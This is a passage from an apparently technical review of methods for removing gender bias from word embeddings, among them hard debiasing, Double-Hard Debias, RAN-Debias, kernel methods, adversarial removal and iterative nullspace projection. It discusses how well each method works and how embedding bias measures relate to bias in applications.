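The average occupation in the Google News vectors has a gender component of about 0.08. If two such words lean toward the same gender and have a cosine of 0.5, the formula gives a cosine of 0.497 after debiasing. Even with components of 0.3, the cosine only falls to 0.45. Gonen and Goldberg wrote that most pairs of words keep their earlier similarity "almost by definition", and for hard debiasing this is literally true. Small changes can still reorder a word's nearest neighbours when many of them are almost equally close, which may be why the correlation for occupations fell as much as it did.

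GN-GloVe needs a slightly different explanation because its vectors are trained from scratch, not edited from existing ones. Apart from the two added gender terms, that training is ordinary GloVe. If "nurse" and "receptionist" appear in similar contexts, GloVe will tend to place them close together in the other 299 coordinates.

Ethayarajh and colleagues called a word unbiased with respect to a pair, such as "man" and "woman", if its entries with the two words are the same in the table of co-occurrence statistics behind the embedding. They proved that projection is equivalent to training on a text that is unbiased with respect to the chosen pairs, provided that the vectors reproduce the table exactly, that they are not first rescaled to length 1, and that projection removes all the directions spanned by the differences between the pairs. Hard debiasing breaks the last two conditions, because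 it rescales the vectors and removes only the main direction. Even when all the conditions hold, the guarantee covers only the pairs used for debiasing. A word made unbiased with respect to "man" and "woman" can still be biased towards "policeman" or "policewoman", because the difference between those two vectors need not be parallel to the difference between "man" and "woman". They suggest that this may explain why words still cluster by gender after debiasing with a handful of pairs.

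### Measuring bias and determining it

Gonen and Goldberg concluded that the gender direction is a way to measure a word's association with gender but does not determine it. In the example above, the first coordinate of every word is half its second, so the second is enough to rebuild the first exactly. Deleting the first coordinate removes one measurement of the bias but leaves the bias in place. In real text, the position of "nurse" comes from thousands of sentences about nurses, which produce both its leaning towards "she" and its closeness to "receptionist".

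If this is right, a direction chosen from the stereotyped words themselves should work better than one chosen from "he" and "she". Du and Joseph (2020) tried this in *MDR Cluster-Debias*. They took the 1,000 words nearest to "he" and the 1,000 nearest to "she", found the direction along which these 2,000 words vary most, and deleted it from every vector. In the example, that direction is (1, 2, 0) scaled to length 1. Deleting it leaves both "nurse" and "captain" at (0, 0, 1) and both "receptionist" and "engineer" at (0, 0, −1), so the words no longer group by stereotype.

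On GloVe vectors, k-means accuracy fell to 53%, close to guessing. Du and Joseph took this as evidence that earlier methods had removed a direction that did not match the one along which the biased words lie. But an RBF classifier trained on 1,000 words still reached 80% accuracy, and the correlation between occupations' original bias and their neighbours was still 0.74. Removing one well-chosen direction was enough to pass the clustering test, but passing it, like having a direct bias of zero, does not show that the rest of the space is free of gender information.

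### Deleting more than one component

A natural response is to delete more of the gender subspace. Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi (2026) tested this in *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?* with GloVe, word2vec and FastText vectors. They applied principal component analysis to the differences between gendered pairs such as he–she and man–woman. The first component accounted for about 48% of the variation, the first five for nearly 80% and the first ten for more than 93%. They then deleted the components cumulatively, starting with the first, and measured the result after each deletion. In a separate experiment they deleted each component on its own.

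When Kresin and colleagues deleted the first component, direct bias fell to near zero in all three embeddings and stayed there. This is almost automatic, because the first component is the usual estimate of the gender direction. WEAT scores fell more slowly, sometimes rose again as more components were deleted, and followed a different course in each embedding. Deleting any single component on its own made little difference to these scores. Kresin and colleagues concluded that the associations WEAT measures are spread over many dimensions.

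The paper plots the WEAT scores on a normalised scale and gives no table of effect sizes, so it is better evidence for the pattern than for how much association remains. The earlier Wikipedia experiment gives some idea of the amount, with an effect size for careers and family of 1.88 before debiasing, 1.81 after hard debiasing with one component, and 1.67 with two. In vectors from Gigaword, a large collection of newswire text, two components lowered it more, from 1.74 to 1.15.

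All these components are directions in which paired gendered words differ, such as "he" and "she" or "uncle" and "aunt". "Nurse" and "receptionist" can also resemble each other along other directions, so deleting every direction in which gendered pairs differ could still leave the second coordinate of the worked example in place.

Each deletion also distorts the embeddings. As Kresin and colleagues deleted more components, the vectors moved steadily further from their original positions, and words lost more of their original neighbours. Hall Maudslay and colleagues found damage even when they deleted only one or two components. They tested analogies that should survive debiasing, such as "boy is to girl as nephew is to niece", and the error rate on Wikipedia vectors rose from 8.7% to 18.8% with the best version of hard debiasing. The method removed some legitimate gender information while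 leaving much of the gender bias in place.

### Labels that come from the embedding

Gonen and Goldberg criticised the original gender direction as a definition of bias but used it to label which words were biased, which looks circular. Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2021) made the most direct criticism of this kind in *Evaluating Metrics for Bias in Word Embeddings*. They argued that the recovered groups may reflect relations unrelated to gender, such as different types of occupation that happen to line up with stereotypes, or that the debiasing may not have been thorough. They therefore did not accept the experiments as evidence against cosine-based measures.

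Incomplete debiasing would be a defence of the measures, but not of the debiasing methods. The original projection is the right label for testing whether hard debiasing has removed the information. Hard debiasing deletes that number from each vector, so the test is whether the number can be predicted from what is left. The circularity matters only for the further claim that the number represents a social stereotype. The crowd workers' ratings that Bolukbasi and colleagues collected give that claim some independent support, but they correlated only moderately with the projection and cover only occupations.

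Better evidence comes from words that researchers chose without using the gender direction. Dawkins compiled 16 stereotypically female occupations and 16 male ones from American labour statistics and human judgements, along with 32 adjectives that writers apply more often to women, such as "gentle", "charming", "hysterical" and "prudish". Each adjective's score is its average cosine with the female occupations minus its average cosine with the male ones. The table gives the mean score over all 32 adjectives, and the mean when explicit gender words such as "he" and "she" replace the occupations.

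| Vectors | Adjectives and explicit gender words | Adjectives and stereotyped occupations |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.0694 | 0.0636 |
| Hard-debiased GloVe | 0.0000 | 0.0465 |
| GN-GloVe without the gender coordinate | −0.0015 | 0.0664 |

Both methods removed the association with explicit gender words. Hard debiasing removed only about a quarter of the association with stereotyped occupations, and GN-GloVe removed none of it. The remaining association is unlikely to be due to chance (p ≤ 0.0003). The labels in this test do not depend on the projection, and the result agrees with that of Gonen and Goldberg.

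Gonen and Goldberg did not repeat their experiments on a control direction unrelated to gender, such as the difference between "hot" and "cold". Embeddings are highly redundant, so the words at the two ends of such a direction might well remain easy to separate after its deletion. The gender result would still be correct, but it would then reflect how word vectors normally behave when one direction is deleted, not anything peculiar to how they store prejudice.

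### The choice of extreme words

The clustering test used 1,000 of the 26,189 words in the Google News vocabulary, or about 4%, and the classifier used 19%. For GN-GloVe the shares were about 2% and 10%. Any method for recovering gender should do best on these words, so an accuracy of 92.5% is little evidence of how well it would do on a typical word. Some of the words at the top of the list, such as "breastfeeding" and "mums", are hardly neutral. They were in the test because the debiasing team's list of gendered words did not include them.

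But such words appear mainly near the top of the lists. The least biased of the 500 female words include "watchdogs", "watercolors" and "diets", and the least biased male ones include "playable", "grinning" and "impersonation". Few people could confidently sort these by gender, yet they were among the words that k-means grouped so accurately. The classifier was given words from five times as far down the lists and was still right for almost nine in ten. The list of occupations, which both debiasing teams had used before, was not selected for extreme bias. Its correlations of 0.606 and 0.792 are less striking than the clustering result, but they are a better guide to how much bias remained in words that an employer's software might process.

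It is also reasonable to give more attention to strongly biased words like "receptionist" when judging a debiasing method, because words with hardly any original bias were never much of a problem.

### Shared meaning or shared gender

Bolukbasi and colleagues had pointed out that "mathematician" and "geometry" would be close even in a text without gender stereotypes. Hall Maudslay and colleagues, whose team included Gonen, gave the similar example of "engineer" and "car". Both words are stereotypically associated with men, but the link between them may have little to do with gender, and in that case debiasing should leave it alone. The male list in the clustering experiment illustrates the difficulty, since "rookie", "training camp", "teammates" and "knee surgery" all belong to sports reporting. K-means may have separated sport from other subjects, and got the genders right because the Google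 News articles about sport are mostly about men.

Hall Maudslay and colleagues helped to distinguish the two explanations by changing the text before training any vectors. In a randomly chosen half of the documents, they swapped gendered words, so that "he" became "she", and first names, using 2,500 male-female pairs matched by how common and how gender-specific each name was. This keeps each article's subject matter but removes most of its connection with gender. If the clusters reflected subject matter alone, they should still appear.

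The clusters became much weaker as measured by V-measure, which is 1 when clusters match the labels perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. The researchers defined the labels with a separate list of 23 word pairs, so the labels did not depend on the pairs used for debiasing. Compared with the untreated vectors, the V-measure fell by 58% on Gigaword, to 0.420, and by 39% on Wikipedia, to 0.609. Hard debiasing with the same names added to its list of pairs reduced it by only 11% and 1%, so the longer list cannot explain the difference. A good part of the clustering must therefore have come from how often words occur near gendered words and names.

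Much of the gender signal also remained after the swap. V-measure falls steeply once clusters are imperfect, so 0.420 still corresponds to about 86% of words in the right cluster, and 0.609 to about 92%, if the errors are spread evenly. An RBF classifier identified the original gender of 88.9% of the Wikipedia words after the swap. Some of this may be gender that the swap missed, since no list of pairs is complete and words such as "uterus" have no counterpart. The rest is presumably subject matter of the kind that Schröder and colleagues had in mind. The experiment can't separate the two, so the 2019 accuracies are best read as upper limits on how much stereotype survived debiasing.

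The adjectives in Dawkins's test give another reason to think that some of what remains is bias. The work itself may explain why "infected" is close to "nurse" and "elegant" is close to "stylist". It is much harder to see why their work would place librarians and auditors, both on the female list, closer than architects and judges to "fickle" or "prudish".

Gonen and Goldberg didn't think the distance between "nurse" and "she" was the main danger, and called analogies of that sort "party tricks". They worried more about a program that learns from a company's past hiring decisions to prefer CV words that mostly men use, and then extends the preference to similar words. Such a program never needs to represent gender, and it makes no difference to the rejected applicant whether the words lie close together because of their subject or because of a stereotype. The classifier experiment shows that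 debiased vectors would allow this kind of generalisation. It doesn't show that any real system generalises this way, because all five experiments examined the vectors themselves and none tested them in a task such as sorting CVs.

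## 2019 to 2021: repaired embeddings and tests in real tasks

After 2019 some researchers tried to build embeddings that would pass tests like Gonen and Goldberg's. Others used debiased vectors in working systems to find out whether the remaining bias caused harm.

### Double-Hard Debias

Hard debiasing deletes a single gender direction, and Wang, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Double-Hard Debias*, suspected that word frequency had distorted that direction. Common and rare words lie in different regions of an embedding regardless of meaning, so if two words differ in frequency as well as gender, the difference between their vectors reflects both. To check this, they trained GloVe on a billion words of text, then trained it again with extra copies of sentences containing "boy". The difference vector between "boy" and "girl" changed in length by 5.8%, while the one between "man" and "woman"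 changed by 1.8%. The angles between the boy–girl vector and those of the other gendered pairs also changed.

Their method therefore deletes a frequency direction before the gender direction. The candidates for the frequency direction are principal components. For each one, the method deletes the component, applies hard debiasing, and runs k-means on the 500 most male-biased and the 500 most female-biased words. It keeps the candidate whose deletion gives the lowest clustering accuracy. This was the second component for GloVe vectors trained on Wikipedia and the eighth for word2vec.

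The table gives the results for GloVe. "Strong" hard debiasing treats every word as neutral, including "he" and "she". The last column is the gap between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences in the WinoBias coreference test.

| Vectors | Clusters matching original bias, 1,000 words | WEAT effect size, career and family | Coreference gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 100% | 1.81 | 29.0 |
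| Hard debiasing | 62.1% | 1.55 | 19.7 |
| Strong hard debiasing | 62.1% | 1.55 | 10.4 |
| Double-Hard Debias | 55.5% | 1.53 | 7.7 |

The clustering accuracy of 55.5% is close to the 50% of a random grouping, but it isn't an independent result, because the program chose the direction that minimized that accuracy. The procedure would also select any direction that separates the two groups of words, whether or not it was related to frequency. WEAT wasn't used to choose the direction, and its effect size hardly changed. Wang and colleagues didn't train a classifier on the repaired vectors, which would have been the harder test. On Du and Joseph's vectors, clustering accuracy was 53%, but a classifier still reached 80%.

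Hard debiasing alone did much better here than in Gonen and Goldberg's test, where the clustering score was 92.5%. The embeddings were different, and Wang and colleagues left the vectors at their original lengths, as Ethayarajh and colleagues had advised. Clustering scores from different papers are therefore hard to compare.

The repair lowered accuracy on analogies only slightly, from 70.8% to 70.4%. On four tests of sorting words into categories such as food and animals, one score rose from 55.6 to 59.6, one stayed the same, and two fell, with the larger drop from 51.2 to 46.7.

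### RAN-Debias

Kumar, Bhotia and colleagues (2020), in *Nurse is Closer to Woman than Surgeon?*, went after the neighbours directly. Their method, RAN-Debias, is named for its three aims: repulsion, attraction and neutralization. For each word's vector w it searches for a replacement w′ that minimises

F(w′) = ⅛ R + ¾ A + ⅛ N

R is the average absolute cosine between w′ and the neighbours that the method is meant to push away. These are the words among w's 100 nearest neighbours for which β, the share of their similarity to w that comes from the gender direction, exceeds 0.05. A is (1 − cos(w′, w))/2, which grows as the new vector moves away from the old one and so protects the word's meaning. N is |cos(w′, g)|, the direct bias.

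In the original GloVe vectors, "housekeeper" is the 29th nearest word to "nurse" and "girlfriend" the 32nd. Hard debiasing moves them to 54th and 74th place, and RAN-Debias moves them to 152nd and 178th. "Midwife" stays second, as it should, because the two jobs are related.

Kumar and colleagues also proposed a measure of the problem, the Gender-based Illicit Proximity Estimate (GIPE). It is roughly the share of a word's 100 nearest neighbours whose β exceeds a threshold, averaged over the vocabulary with more weight on words that are themselves such neighbours of other words. With a threshold of 0.05, GIPE was 0.038 for GloVe, 0.015 after hard debiasing and 0.006 after RAN-Debias. GN-GloVe scored 0.052, worse than the untreated GloVe vectors.

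RAN-Debias pushes away exactly the neighbours that GIPE counts, so a low score is unsurprising. By this measure, only about 4% of neighbours in untreated GloVe are suspect, even though k-means sorts the same kind of vectors by gender almost perfectly. β counts only the similarity that disappears when the gender direction is deleted, which is very little for most pairs of words. GIPE therefore misses much of the similarity that keeps words grouped by gender. Kumar and colleagues reported neither the clustering test nor the classifier test for RAN-Debias.

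They did report a large improvement in coreference resolution, where the gap between scores on stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences fell from 30.2 points to 0.4. The stereotypical score dropped from 76.2 to 61.4, and the anti-stereotypical score rose from 46.0 to 61.8. The average of the two barely changed, and neither did the score on ordinary text. One would expect this pattern from a system that had stopped using stereotypes as a clue, because it would lose the correct answers they had produced and avoid the mistakes they had caused.

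The exact size of such gaps is somewhat uncertain. Zhao and colleagues had measured a gap of 20.5 points for GN-GloVe, but Wang and colleagues measured 12.0 on the same type of sentence, using the vectors Zhao's team had released. Differences of several points between methods may therefore reflect how a team trained its coreference system, though a fall of 30 points is harder to explain that way.

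RAN-Debias changed the scores on five collections of human similarity ratings by less than one point each. Its main drawback is the computation needed to find the neighbours of all 274,724 words it debiases. This computation grows with the square of the number of words.

### Is gender a linear subspace?

Both repairs still rely on a gender direction. The best argument that projection can work at all comes from the theorem of Ethayarajh and colleagues, and its proof is short. GloVe and skip-gram approximately factorise a table of co-occurrence statistics. The entry for "nurse" and "man" is the dot product of the vector for "nurse" with a second vector, man_c, which represents "man" in its role as a neighbour. "Nurse" has equal entries for "man" and "woman" exactly when

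nurse · (man_c − woman_c) = 0

If the neighbour vectors are scaled copies of the ordinary word vectors, this condition is equivalent to nurse · (man − woman) = 0, which projection ensures.

So projection works if it removes every direction in which the chosen pairs differ, but the theorem provides no way to determine when the list of pairs is complete. Each new pair can add another direction to remove. In a 300-dimensional embedding, 300 pairs with linearly independent differences would span the entire space, and removing all those directions would reduce every word vector to zero.

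Ethayarajh and colleagues also criticized the list of words that hard debiasing leaves gendered. The list included "wolf cub" and omitted "godfather". Among strongly gendered analogies, debiasing with this list preserved 80.0% of the stereotypical ones but only 16.5% of the appropriate ones. When they changed only the rule for choosing which words to debias, the figures became 36.7% and 94.9%. Some of the early method's failures therefore came from its word list, not from projection.

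Vargas and Cotterell (2020), in *Exploring the Linear Subspace Hypothesis in Gender Bias Mitigation*, questioned the more basic assumption that gender bias fits into a subspace, which is flat like a line or a plane. They saw no reason in advance why something so complex should, so they built a nonlinear version of hard debiasing and checked whether it removed more bias.

Their version uses kernel principal component analysis, which first maps each vector to a longer one with extra coordinates, such as products of the original coordinates. A curved pattern in the original space can become flat in the new one. For example, a linear classifier fails on a pattern that depends on the product of two coordinates unless that product is itself a coordinate. The method finds the gender components in the larger space and deletes them there. It doesn't need to compute the long vectors, because a kernel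 function gives their dot products directly.

Vargas and Cotterell then repeated two of Gonen and Goldberg's tests. The table compares linear deletion with three kernels.

| Test | Before | Linear | RBF kernel | Sigmoid kernel | Laplace kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender classifier accuracy, Google News | 97.4% | 70.2% | 71.6% | 71.5% | 72.0% |
| Gender classifier accuracy, GloVe | 97.8% | 75.7% | 75.4% | 75.3% | 91.4% |
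| Occupations: original bias and male neighbours, Google News | 0.740 | 0.675 | 0.678 | 0.675 | 0.708 |
| The same correlation, GloVe | 0.758 | 0.675 | 0.681 | 0.680 | 0.715 |

The nonlinear versions did no better, and the Laplace kernel did clearly worse on GloVe. These results support only the conclusion that the kernels tested capture nothing important that the linear method misses, which is narrower than Vargas and Cotterell's conclusion that a linear subspace captures gender bias well. After either linear or nonlinear deletion, a classifier still identified the gender of at least 70% of words, where guessing would give 50%, and the correlation for occupations had fallen only slightly. Vargas and Cotterell warn that another nonlinear technique may work better. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022) applied kernels to a different erasure method, partly because Gonen and Goldberg had cast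 doubt on this one.

Even if gender is encoded linearly, gendered word pairs may not reveal all of its directions. After hard debiasing, Dawkins's linear classifier did nearly as well as the nonlinear one, so linear methods could still recover most of the remaining information, which lay outside the subspace that the pairs define.

*Neutralizing Gender Bias in Word Embeddings with Latent Disentanglement and Counterfactual Generation* (Shin, Song and colleagues, 2020) replaced projection with a neural network. The network learned to split each word's representation into 295 numbers for meaning and 5 for gender, with a penalty whenever the 295 could predict the 5. It neutralises a word by generating a version with the opposite gender and taking the midpoint between the two. In ratings of analogies by eighteen people, the score for freedom from gender bias rose from 0.447 to 0.615, but the score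 for making sense fell from 0.875 to 0.744. Shin and colleagues also used the vectors in three standard language tasks, such as recognising names, but measured only the loss of accuracy, not bias.

### Biographies and the TPR gap

A dataset published early in 2019 let researchers test for bias in a task with more obvious stakes. *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019) collected 397,340 short biographies from a public archive of web pages. Each begins with a sentence that gives the person's occupation, such as "Nancy Lee is a registered nurse". A classifier reads the rest of the biography and predicts which of 28 occupations that sentence named. Recruiting software performs a similar task when it searches the web for candidates. The pronouns in each biography show whether the writer describes the person as a man or a woman.

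The researchers measured bias by the true positive rate (TPR), the share of people in an occupation whom the classifier correctly assigns to it. The TPR gap is the difference between the two genders:

Gap(occupation) = TPR(women) − TPR(men)

If the classifier identifies 60% of female surgeons and 70% of male ones, the gap for surgeons is −0.10. Such a gap can compound an existing imbalance. If 20 of 100 surgeons are women, the classifier identifies 12 women and 56 men, so women are 20% of the surgeons but only about 18% of those it identifies. De-Arteaga and colleagues proved that this happens whenever a gender is in the minority in an occupation and has the lower TPR.

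De-Arteaga and colleagues trained three kinds of classifier, one of which averaged the word embeddings in each biography. In all three, the more women there were in an occupation, the more the classifier favoured women in it, with correlations between 0.82 and 0.86. They then deleted first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" from the texts. The gaps between women and men shrank, but the correlations were still between 0.71 and 0.74. They compared this scrubbing to the curtain at orchestra auditions, which hides the musicians but still lets the jury hear their shoes.

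### Debiased vectors in an occupation classifier

In *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification*, Prost, Thain and Bolukbasi (2019) used the biographies to test hard debiasing, which Bolukbasi had helped invent. They trained the same neural network with different GloVe vectors and averaged the absolute TPR gap over the 28 occupations. They also trained a probe to predict each person's gender from the network's last hidden layer.

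| Vectors | Occupation accuracy | Average TPR gap | Gender probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 81.8% | 0.091 | 86% |
| GloVe, with gendered words scrubbed from the text | 80.4% | 0.070 | 68% |
| Hard debiasing | 80.7% | 0.119 | 88% |
| Strong hard debiasing | 81.7% | 0.069 | 66% |

Standard hard debiasing made the classifier more biased and slightly increased the gender information in the network. Strong debiasing reduced both with almost no loss of accuracy. It removes the gender component from every word's vector and also equalizes gendered pairs, so "he" and "she" end up with the same vector. The network can still detect that a pronoun is present, which may be why strong debiasing reduced accuracy less than scrubbing did.

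Some of the gender leakage behind the probe's 66% accuracy is unavoidable. Based on the dataset's counts, a program that knew only each person's occupation could guess their gender correctly about 63% of the time. This is because most nurses in the dataset are women and most surgeons are men. Any network that predicts occupations well will therefore let a probe do better than chance. After strong debiasing, the probe detected little about gender beyond what the occupation implied.

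Prost and colleagues attributed the harmful effect of standard debiasing to the removal of noise. About 95% of the words in a biography are neutral, and their small, irregular gender components obscure the gender signal from words such as "she". Hard debiasing removes the gender components of neutral words but keeps those of gendered words, which makes the signal easier to detect.

This is plausible, but one of their results doesn't fit it. They used projection to remove the gender direction from every word, including "he" and "she", and skipped the equalizing step. The gap should have fallen, but it was 0.103, higher than with untreated GloVe. They suggested that projection alone doesn't adequately handle explicit gender words, which can still differ in other directions. Chance may also have contributed, since they give only one figure for each set of vectors. Equalizing alone gave a gap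 of 0.080, so merging "he" with "she" seems to have mattered more than removing the gender direction.

The harm in this experiment came from words that hard debiasing leaves gendered on purpose, not from the hidden groups that Gonen and Goldberg had found. Those groups could still contribute to the average gap of 0.069 that remained after strong debiasing, but so could real differences in how men and women in the same job describe their work. Part of the gap must also be noise, because an average of absolute gaps counts every chance difference as bias, and some of the samples are small. The test set contains only about 20 female rappers, for example.

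### Embedding measures and application bias

Results from one classifier can't establish whether measures of bias in embeddings generally predict bias in applications. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) examined this question with hundreds of trained models in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*. They wrote that research on debiasing embeddings depends on the hypothesis that it will reduce bias in applications, and they knew of no study that had confirmed this.

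The researchers started from word2vec and FastText vectors and deliberately made many versions of each, some less biased than the original and some more. One method removed some of the sentences that fit a stereotype, or some that contradict it, from the training text. The other edited the finished vectors, moving words such as "she" and "housekeeper" closer together or further apart. For each version, they computed the WEAT effect size and trained a system for coreference resolution or hate speech detection, the latter in both English and Spanish. They then measured how much the system's precision or recall differed between groups. Recall is the true positive rate, and precision is the share of a system's positive answers that are correct.

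WEAT is a good guide only if the two measures rise and fall together. They correlated moderately for coreference with word2vec, but not with FastText. In English hate speech detection, higher WEAT scores went with larger gaps in recall when the team edited the vectors, but with smaller gaps when it changed the training text. In Spanish, the measures showed no positive correlation overall for bias against either women or migrants. The researchers advised against using WEAT to measure progress in debiasing.

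Their study is weaker evidence about hard debiasing than its title suggests, because they left out projection methods. Citing Gonen and Goldberg, they expected such methods to produce "superficial bias changes in WEAT without changing downstream bias". In the experiments that did test projection, downstream bias did change, but in opposite directions. Hard debiasing reduced the coreference gap by a third to a half and increased the gap in the biographies.

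Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, found another weakness, which was that the WEAT word lists often measured a different bias from the one in the application. For example, one list concerned mathematics and the arts, while the coreference test concerned occupations. When they repeated the analysis with word lists taken from each application's own test data, WEAT and a second embedding measure had moderate to high correlations with some measures of application bias, but little or no correlation with others. This mismatch may therefore explain some of the earlier result, but not all.

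Classifier-based measures are closer to the 2019 experiments than WEAT is, but they have a similar problem. In 2022 Orgad and colleagues proposed one for language models, which correlated strongly with bias in applications when they computed both on the same dataset. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) reports that when researchers computed the measure on WinoBias sentences instead, the squared correlation was only 0.025. The problem persists with newer models. The literature review in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (August 2026) lists cases where a model's internal bias score changes but its behaviour does not.

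### Recoverable bias as a warning

The comparison by Wang and colleagues shows why a test like Gonen and Goldberg's can't measure harm. Ordinary and strong hard debiasing both score 62.1% on the clustering test, because they treat neutral words identically and the test leaves out gendered words. But the coreference gap was 19.7 points with ordinary hard debiasing and 10.4 with the strong version.

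Whether a system uses recoverable information depends on what it learns to do. An occupation classifier trained on biographies in which most nurses are women can reduce its errors by treating signs that a person is a woman as evidence that she is a nurse. If a program used the same word embeddings to sort news articles by date, gender would help little and the program would be unlikely to learn to use it, even though a probe could recover gender from the embeddings just as easily.

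If a set of vectors contained no information about gender, a system that received only those vectors could not learn to discriminate by gender, even if its training data were biased. Gonen and Goldberg showed in 2019 that hard debiasing and GN-GloVe do not guarantee this. Anyone who uses these embeddings therefore still has to test each finished system for bias, and test it again if the task or the training data change.

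## 2020 to 2022: learning which directions to delete

Hard debiasing deletes a direction that people choose in advance, but the 2019 experiments showed that gender information remains in the other directions. Another approach is to train a classifier to predict gender and then remove the information it uses. Researchers first did this with neural networks trained against each other, and from 2020 with a series of linear classifiers.

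### Adversarial removal

Adversarial removal uses three networks. An encoder turns a text into a vector. A main classifier uses the vector to predict a task label y, such as whether a tweet is happy or sad, and an adversary uses the same vector to predict a protected attribute z, such as the author's gender. The adversary learns to make as few mistakes as possible, while the encoder learns to minimise

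L(y) − λ L(z)

where L(y) is the main classifier's loss, L(z) is the adversary's loss and λ sets the balance between them. The minus sign means that the encoder's own loss falls when the adversary does badly. If the adversary ends up guessing, it is tempting to conclude that the vectors no longer contain the attribute.

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested that conclusion on tweets, balanced so that guessing would be 50% accurate. Their race labels came from a program that used the author's location and wording, so the labels partly reflect dialect. When they trained an encoder only to predict sentiment, a separate classifier identified race from its vectors with 64.5% accuracy. They then trained an encoder with an adversary, whose accuracy fell to 49.0%. But when they froze that encoder and trained a new classifier on its vectors,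 using the adversary's architecture and training data, the new classifier reached 56.0%. On tweets not used in the adversarial training, it reached 59.7%.

A likely reason is that the encoder keeps changing while the adversary learns, so the adversary is always slightly out of date, whereas the new classifier learns from an encoder that no longer changes. Stronger adversaries helped only a little. Using five adversaries at once reduced the new classifier's accuracy from 56.0% to 54.8%, and with ten the encoder could no longer learn the main task.

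Elazar and Goldberg's classifiers also recovered gender (58.5% accuracy) and age (57.3%) from encoders trained to detect whether a tweet mentions another user. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (Barrett, Kementchedjhieva, Elazar and colleagues, 2019) found that these two results did not generalise. On new tweets from the original collection, the classifiers still did slightly better than chance, at about 54% for gender and 53% for age. On other collections of tweets, blogs and reviews, they mostly scored within about two points of 50%. Even without an adversary, the encoders leaked almost nothing that carried over to new collections, so there had been little general bias to remove. The team did not retest race, for which the leakage had been larger. The results show that a classifier's success on one sample may reflect quirks of that sample, but they don't show that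 adversarial removal works.

The difficulty remained in 2026, when Parikh, Petersen and colleagues tried several removal methods on chest X-rays and tabular data, including adversarial training on the X-rays (*Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*). Every method left some demographic information that a new classifier could recover.

Adversarial training also needs a main task, but people share word embeddings so that others can use them for many tasks. In *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018) applied adversarial training to a program that completes analogies. They trained the adversary to recover the answer's component along a gender direction, and they left the word vectors unchanged. This can debias one program, but it doesn't produce a debiased embedding that others can use.

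### Iterative nullspace projection

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, combined the projection of hard debiasing with the learned classifiers of adversarial removal. Gonen and Goldberg were both on the team. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), works as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the attribute from the vectors. Its weights form a vector w.
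2. Delete every vector's component along w, so that x becomes x′ = x − (x·w / w·w) w.
3. Train a new classifier on the edited vectors, delete its direction as well, and keep going.
4. Stop when a new classifier does no better than always guessing the most common class.

The nullspace of w is the set of vectors x for which w·x = 0. Step 2 moves every word into it, so the old classifier's weighted sum is zero for every word and the classifier becomes useless. With three or more classes, the classifier has one set of weights per class, and the projection deletes all those directions together.

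When the process reaches step 4, the vectors are linearly guarded: no linear classifier can predict the attribute from them better than a constant guess. In practice, researchers often choose the number of rounds in advance or stop at a set threshold. Ravfogel and colleagues used 35 rounds for word vectors. *Reason to Rote* (2025), a study of memorisation in language models, stopped once accuracy fell below 10%, which took at most three rounds.

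A small example shows why one round may not be enough. Suppose that each word has a gender score s and an unrelated property n, such as how formal it is, and that the embedding stores the word as (s + n, n). A classifier can recover s exactly by subtracting the second coordinate from the first, so w = (1, −1). Deleting that direction gives

(s + n, n) − (s/2)(1, −1) = (n + s/2, n + s/2)

The old classifier now outputs zero for every word, but both coordinates still tend to be higher when s is higher. A second classifier can use this correlation, and deleting its direction leaves (0, 0). INLP has then removed both gender and n. Deleting only the first coordinate would have removed gender and kept all of n, leaving (0, n).

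Projection never moves two words further apart, and it leaves the distance between them unchanged if they have the same component along w. INLP therefore breaks up groups of male and female words by moving the groups together, not by separating words within a group, such as "nurse" and "receptionist".

### Results on word vectors

Ravfogel and colleagues applied INLP to the 150,000 most common words in GloVe. They labeled words by their projection onto the difference between the vectors for "he" and "she", then trained the classifiers on examples from the 7,500 most male-biased words, the 7,500 most female-biased and 7,500 neutral ones. Unlike hard debiasing, INLP uses this projection only to label the words, then searches for any direction that helps predict the labels.

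| Test | Before | After 35 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM, male or female | 100% | 49.3% |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | – | 85.0% |
| SVM with RBF kernel | – | chance |
| Overlap of clusters with gender (V-measure) | 100% | 0.31% |
| Occupations: correlation of original bias with bias by neighbours | 0.852 | 0.734 |

This result is much better than that of hard debiasing or GN-GloVe. The clusters disappeared, and the three WEAT tests with first names no longer showed significant associations (p = 0.855, 0.302 and 0.761). The RBF-kernel SVM, the type of classifier that had recovered gender in 2019, did no better than chance.

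But a small neural network still identified the gender of 85% of the words. The two nonlinear classifiers probably differ in their results because the RBF kernel relies on distances, and words of the same gender no longer cluster together. A neural network can learn other patterns, such as one that depends on the product of two coordinates. Ravfogel and colleagues expected some nonlinear information to survive, since INLP is designed only to defeat linear classifiers. Their result also shows that it is risky to declare a property erased because one nonlinear classifier failed to detect it.

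For occupations, the share of variation that the neighbours account for fell from 73% to 54%, about the same drop as for hard debiasing on the Google News vectors. "Nurse" can keep the same neighbours even when female words as a whole no longer form a cluster. Ravfogel and colleagues pointed out that this measure may overstate the remaining bias, because it counts neighbours by their original bias. "Chemist" might still count as male because it is close to other scientific professions that were originally male-biased in the embeddings.

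They also checked whether INLP did better only because it deletes more directions. They compared ten rounds of INLP with deleting the differences between the ten gendered pairs that Bolukbasi and colleagues had used. A linear classifier then identified gender with 54.4% accuracy after INLP and 80.7% after the hand-picked deletions. If the ten rounds used the three-class classifier from the main experiment, they may have deleted more than ten directions, which would make the comparison less fair. Still, 80.7% is high after deleting every direction that the ten pairs supply, which supports the suspicion from 2019 that stereotypes affect parts of the space in which "he" and "she" do not differ.

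### Results on tweets and biographies

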